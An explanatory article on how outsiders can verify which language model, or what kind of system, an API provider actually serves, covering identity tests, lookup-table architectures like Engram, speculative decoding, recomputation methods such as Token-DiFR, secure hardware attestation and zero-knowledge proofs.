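On August 20, 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. Constantin's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026) reported that it was free, accepted a million tokens of context and came from an unnamed provider. Developers used it to write code and tried to work out who had made it. According to 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), the most popular guess was the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5 series, because the tokenizer, error messages and some habits of wording were similar. By August 26, Сизов's *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* (2026) was reporting another theory, that it was an unreleased Microsoft model.

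People could recognise Ox Alpha as a language model without knowing who made it. But if a company has released no other version of a model, outsiders have no reference sample for it, so comparing it with every known model should fail to identify it. Anonymous launches are fairly common. The article by 极客公园 lists three from earlier in 2026 whose makers later became known. Pony Alpha was an early version of GLM-5, Hunter Alpha came from Xiaomi, and Elephant Alpha came from Ant Group.

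The Bayes example can include this possibility. Suppose the tester divides the networks' total of 0.6 equally among A, B, C and "some other network", giving each 0.15. After a pass, each has a probability of 0.25, so there is a one-in-four chance that the model is not A, B or C. A classifier that can choose only among those three will still name one of them. Parikh says his method assigns an unseen model to its nearest relative, and he has not tested a way to reject such models.

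Recognising that a model is new is difficult. *FLIPS* (2026) identifies models, each with a particular configuration, from patterns in the "random" sequences they produce. When every candidate was known, it was right 76.6% of the time. When some were new, it flagged only 41.1% of the samples from new ones, and only 22.9% of the samples it flagged as new were.

### What a match is worth

If an identity test finds no difference, Bayes' rule again gives the value of the result. With a 5% false positive rate, the genuine model passes 95% of the time, and a substitute passes whenever the test fails to detect it. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of the genuine model against that substitute by

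0.95 / (1 − power)

Gao and colleagues measured the MMD test's power with Llama 3.1 8B as the reference. They compared characters instead of tokens so they could include models that split text into tokens differently. The last column follows from the formula.

| Possible substitute for Llama 3.1 8B | Power | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| The same model at 8 bits | 7% | 1.02 |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% | 1.4 |
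| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 4.0 |
| The same model at 4 bits | 100% | 190 or more |
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini | 100% | 190 or more |

The same passing result is strong evidence that the service is not running OLMo 7B, but almost no evidence that it is not running an 8-bit copy. A tester who reports only that the service "matched" doesn't tell readers which substitutes the test could have detected.

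A confidence interval is more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict. Suppose "mat" comes up 665 times in 1,000 answers. The 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from 63.6% to 69.4%, so the service is probably within three percentage points of the reference on this prompt. Quadrupling the sample halves the interval, but no finite sample shrinks it to a single value. The tester has to decide what difference is small enough to be harmless and collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

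Even a precise result covers only the kinds of prompts that the tester tried. Suppose a provider trains the genuine model further so that its replies change only when a prompt mentions a certain product, which happens in one request in 1,000. A test with 250 randomly chosen requests has a 78% chance of never mentioning the product. The tester would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of including one that does, and would still have to notice the unusual reply.

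## Mixed systems, dishonest providers and evidence beyond the outputs

Each candidate in the Bayes example was either a neural network or a lookup table. Many real systems combine the two, so a tester first has to decide what counts as a genuine network.

### Networks that use stored documents

When a customer asks an airline's assistant about refunds, the service may fetch the relevant page of the airline's rules, add it to the prompt and run the network. The facts come from storage, but the network still calculates every next-token distribution, so the system should pass a sound type test. Some designs, such as REALM and RETRO, connect the network to an outside store more closely. According to *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026), such a store can grow or change without expensive retraining. Editing the store changes the replies but not the network, so an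 older reference sample may no longer match.

Other systems mix probabilities instead of text. Suppose a service gives the toy network a weight of 0.7 and the unsmoothed counts after "landed on the" a weight of 0.3. "Mat" then has a probability of 0.7 × 66.5% + 0.3 × 57.1% = 63.7%. Another service could randomly pick a source for each token, sampling from the network 70% of the time and from the counts 30%. Any given text would be equally likely to come from either service, so nobody could tell them apart from text alone.

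If "genuine" means that a network calculates every distribution by itself, the airline's assistant qualifies and the two mixtures don't. A customer who ordered a named model may want a stricter rule that also forbids the provider from adding to the prompt.

### A lookup table inside the network

Cheng and colleagues, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, put a lookup table inside the network itself. Their module, Engram, stores vectors for short runs of tokens. An ordinary network needs several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person, and a stored vector can save it some of that work. At each position, Engram follows these steps:

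1. Merge tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens.
3. Use hash functions, which are fixed formulas that scatter inputs across the rows of a table, to find a row for each run in each of eight tables. About 10^15 three-token runs are possible, so many have to share a row, but two runs rarely share all eight.
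4. Join the rows into one vector and compare it with the hidden vector, which reflects the whole prompt. A good match gives a weight close to 1, and a poor match gives a weight close to 0.
5. Multiply the stored information by this weight and add it to the hidden vector, which continues through the remaining layers.

The weights were high at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Cheng and colleagues also compared two models that each had 26.7 billion parameters (stored numbers) and used the same amount of computation per token. The model with Engram scored 60.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the model without it scored 57.4%. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, they scored 55.9% and 50.9% respectively.

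With its table switched off, a trained model kept only 29% to 44% of its original performance on factual questions, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. These figures are rough because the model was trained with the table and never learned to work without it.

Alibaba's Qwen team built a similar table into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released on August 26, 2026. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving software SGLang, calls the model an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that next-token prediction kept improving as the tables grew, but benchmark scores levelled off. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that averages the stored vectors with the current token's vector before the first layer.

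| System | Network parameters | N-gram table parameters | Table's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram-27B | 21.0 billion | 5.7 billion | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 51 billion | 29% |
| Engram-40B | 21.0 billion | 18.5 billion | 47% |
| Engram speed test | 8 billion | 100 billion | 93% |

In the speed test, Cheng and colleagues kept the table in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics processor (GPU), which reduced the model's output speed by only 2.8%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes the lookups as well suited to a shared memory pool because they need so little computation.

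The share of parameters in a lookup table doesn't settle whether a system is a genuine network. Most of the last system's parameters are in such a table, but the table stores no answers or probabilities, and each entry depends on at most three tokens. The network combines the entries with the rest of the prompt and computes the output through an ordinary last layer. The rank test should therefore still show a limit at the hidden size, which is 2,560 for the two Engram models, and changing a word far back in the prompt should still change the output. Every ordinary language model also begins by looking up a stored vector for each token, so a rule that genuine networks look nothing up would exclude them all.

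### Two computations with one output distribution

Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up a large model, shows that very different computations can produce exactly the same output distribution. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small draft model suggests the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one run, which can be much faster than generating them one at a time. For a suggested token x, let q(x) be its probability under the draft model and p(x) its probability under the large model.

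1. Accept x with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)).
2. After a rejection, discard x and all later suggestions. Draw a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).
3. If the large model accepts every suggestion, draw one more token from its own distribution.

For example, suppose the toy network is the large model and the draft model gives "mat", "floor" and "roof" probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

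| Token | Draft model (q) | Large model (p) | Suggested and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 50.0% | 66.5% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 66.5% |
| floor | 30.0% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0% | 24.5% |
| roof | 20.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0% | 9.0% |

The draft model suggests "floor" and "roof" too often, so the large model rejects some of those suggestions and always replaces them with "mat". In general, if the large model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the token is suggested and accepted with probability min(p, q) and drawn after a rejection with probability max(0, p − q). These two probabilities add up to p. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) gives an independent proof.

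The proof works for any draft model, including a lookup table. Leviathan and colleagues used a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, to draft translations for a network with 11 billion parameters. The network accepted about 20% of the suggestions, which made it 1.25 times as fast. Some of the words in the translation therefore came from a table of counts, but no test of the text can detect this, because every possible translation is exactly as probable as it would be from the network alone.

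Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, compared about 9,200 tokens generated with speculative decoding to about as many generated without it. If both methods had the same output distribution, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 97.6% of the time. The comparison pooled tokens from all the prompts and ignored their order, so the proof is much better evidence than the experiment that the distributions are the same.

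Rounding can still cause small differences in practice. On one type of software, Chordiya found that checking several tokens together instead of one at a time shifted the logits by up to about 0.1, even without speculative decoding. The guarantee also depends on the checking step, because a service that accepted every suggestion from the draft model would produce that model's distribution.

### Networks trained to imitate

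Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run. Chordiya notes that, unlike speculative decoding, distillation doesn't guarantee that the student will match the teacher's distribution.

The student is a neural network, so it passes every sound type test, even if it imitates the teacher badly. Only an identity test can expose it, and a better imitation takes more answers to detect. Suppose the teacher answers "mat" 66.5% of the time and the student 64%. With a 5% false positive rate, a tester needs about 2,800 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the gap raises this to about 11,000.

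A network can also imitate something that isn't a network. If it learned to reproduce a five-token n-gram model, it would fail the window test. The tester would correctly conclude that the system used only a short context, but would be wrong to conclude that it wasn't a network.

### An audit of the substitution tests

Cai and colleagues tried several identity tests, mainly on copies of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models stored at 8 bits per number.

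In one test, classifiers were trained to tell a quantized copy's text from the original model's, using 10,000 samples from each. Across eight copies and four types of classifier, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. The same approach had worked on less subtle swaps in earlier work by other researchers, where classifiers distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80%.

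Asking the models to identify themselves was no more useful. Their answers included their family or developer but not their size or precision, and direct questions about those details succeeded less than 5% of the time. Even the family names became unreliable when the models had hidden instructions to claim to be Meta's LLaMA.

Benchmark scores barely changed either. On MMLU, all five 8-bit copies scored within half a percentage point of the originals. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the copy of Llama 3 70B scored higher than the original, 33.2% compared with 29.6%. A few gaps were larger, such as on a mathematics test where the copy of Llama 3 8B scored 15.2% and the original 20.4%, but a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature could blame a low score on the temperature.

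The two-sample test based on the MMD did better on large models, but it failed when Cai and colleagues mixed the copy's answers with the original's. With 20% of the answers coming from the copy, power fell to about 5%, the same as the false positive rate. Power drops because mixing shrinks the MMD. If a substitute supplies a share ρ of the answers, every difference in probability is multiplied by ρ. The MMD adds up squared differences, so it is multiplied by ρ². At 20%, the toy example's MMD falls from 0.042 to 0.0017, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many samples.

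Cai and colleagues first described logprobs as the strongest software evidence, even though the same model's logprobs varied with the hardware and software. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, they conclude that this variation prevents the method from working in real services, and they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Their experiments support this conclusion for quantized copies and diluted substitution, but later fingerprinting studies have identified many outright swaps.

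In later audits, researchers have also tried harder to separate substitution from honest changes. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of substitutions with a different base model and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model ran with a different reasoning effort. For diluted substitution, Miao and colleagues estimate the share of requests sent to the substitute.

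A dishonest provider may also serve test traffic differently from ordinary traffic. A customer who wants to know which system answered an ordinary request therefore needs evidence that covers that reply.

### Recomputing a reply

Anyone with the claimed model's weights can run the model again and check whether it gives the same reply. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a Qwen model with greedy decoding produced 80 different outputs.

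Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for these errors and also works with random sampling. Most modern serving software picks each token by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they get the same noise, and almost no randomness is left.

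For example, suppose the seed gives noise of −0.4 for "mat", 1.1 for "floor" and 0.3 for "roof" at T = 1. Adding the toy network's logits gives totals of 1.6, 2.1 and 0.3, so the reply should contain "floor". If it contains "mat" instead, the token's score is 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5. Rounding errors rarely produce a gap that large, but a different model or temperature often does. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from honest runs.

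In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The results were weaker when the two sides used different GPUs, and for one Qwen model the test was then poor at detecting a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

The method adds no overhead for the provider. The checker has to process the whole reply, but can do so in one pass, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also describes. Karvonen and colleagues say that this is often three to five times as fast as generating text. The provider and checker must agree on the sampling procedure. Speculative decoding uses random numbers differently, so the same seed can produce a different token even though the distribution is the same.

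If the service doesn't share its seed, the checker can still recompute the probabilities of the returned tokens, but has to allow for the sampling randomness that a shared seed would remove. *API-TAIL* (2026) takes this approach. Its null hypothesis includes undisclosed settings, such as temperature and repetition penalties, so that an honest provider doesn't fail for choosing its own.

A close match under a shared seed is strong evidence that this particular reply is what the claimed model would have written. It supports the provider's claim about which model was used, and also the claim that the system is a network, because the checker knows that the weights belong to one. It doesn't show who ran the network, since a provider could have forwarded the request to another company with the same weights. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can do the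 check.

Providers can also send a short fingerprint of the network's internal values with each reply, typically 5 to 20 bytes per token. Karvonen and colleagues' version detects 4-bit copies almost perfectly from two tokens. A valid fingerprint shows that the network processed the text, but the network may not have written it. A person could write the reply, and the provider could then run it through the genuine network to get a valid fingerprint.

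### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the owner of the machine can't alter or read. Cai and colleagues built a language model service this way, using Nvidia's secure GPU features together with a secure main processor. It provides evidence in four steps:

1. The hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the data change, of the operating system's core files as it starts. Those files in turn check the rest of the disk.
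2. The serving program checks the hash of the model's weights and creates a cryptographic key for connections with customers.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the hash from the first step.
4. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the published program, and confirms that the connection uses the program's key.

They measured the cost in 2025 with Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100.

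| Measure | Requests at once | Ordinary mode | Secure mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −3% |

The last row matters most to a busy provider because customers pay by the token. But results from one small model on one GPU are weak evidence of the overhead for a model spread across many machines.

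The signed report identifies the program, so anyone who reads the published code can see whether it runs a network, searches documents or returns saved replies. This shows the system's type more directly than any output test. The report also proves which model is running if the model is open, because anyone can calculate the hash of its weights. For a closed model, it shows only that the provider uses the same weights under that name each time. The evidence applies to a particular request if the customer sent it over the verified connection.

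This requires the provider to buy suitable hardware, publish its serving program and offer the reports. The customer then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer rather than the provider's honesty.

### Cryptographic proofs of the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware too. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove mathematically that a network with those weights produced given outputs from a given prompt.

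These proofs are still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, per token for Llama 2 7B. At that rate, a 2,000-token reply would take 61 days. Another system, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds to generate the commitment for Llama 2 13B and 803 seconds to prove one run of the network.

Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days to generate the commitments for a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to generate the proofs. The estimate is probably too high because it counts both steps once for every token. The weights don't change, so the provider can reuse the commitment, and a single pass over the finished reply gives the logits at every position. Even if one 803-second proof covered the whole reply, generating it would take over 13 minutes.

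A proof that covers only the logits has the same gap as a fingerprint, because someone else could have written the text. If the proof also covers the random choice of each token, with a seed that the provider couldn't pick to suit a particular reply, it shows that the committed network generated that reply to that request. The customer still needs separate evidence that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.
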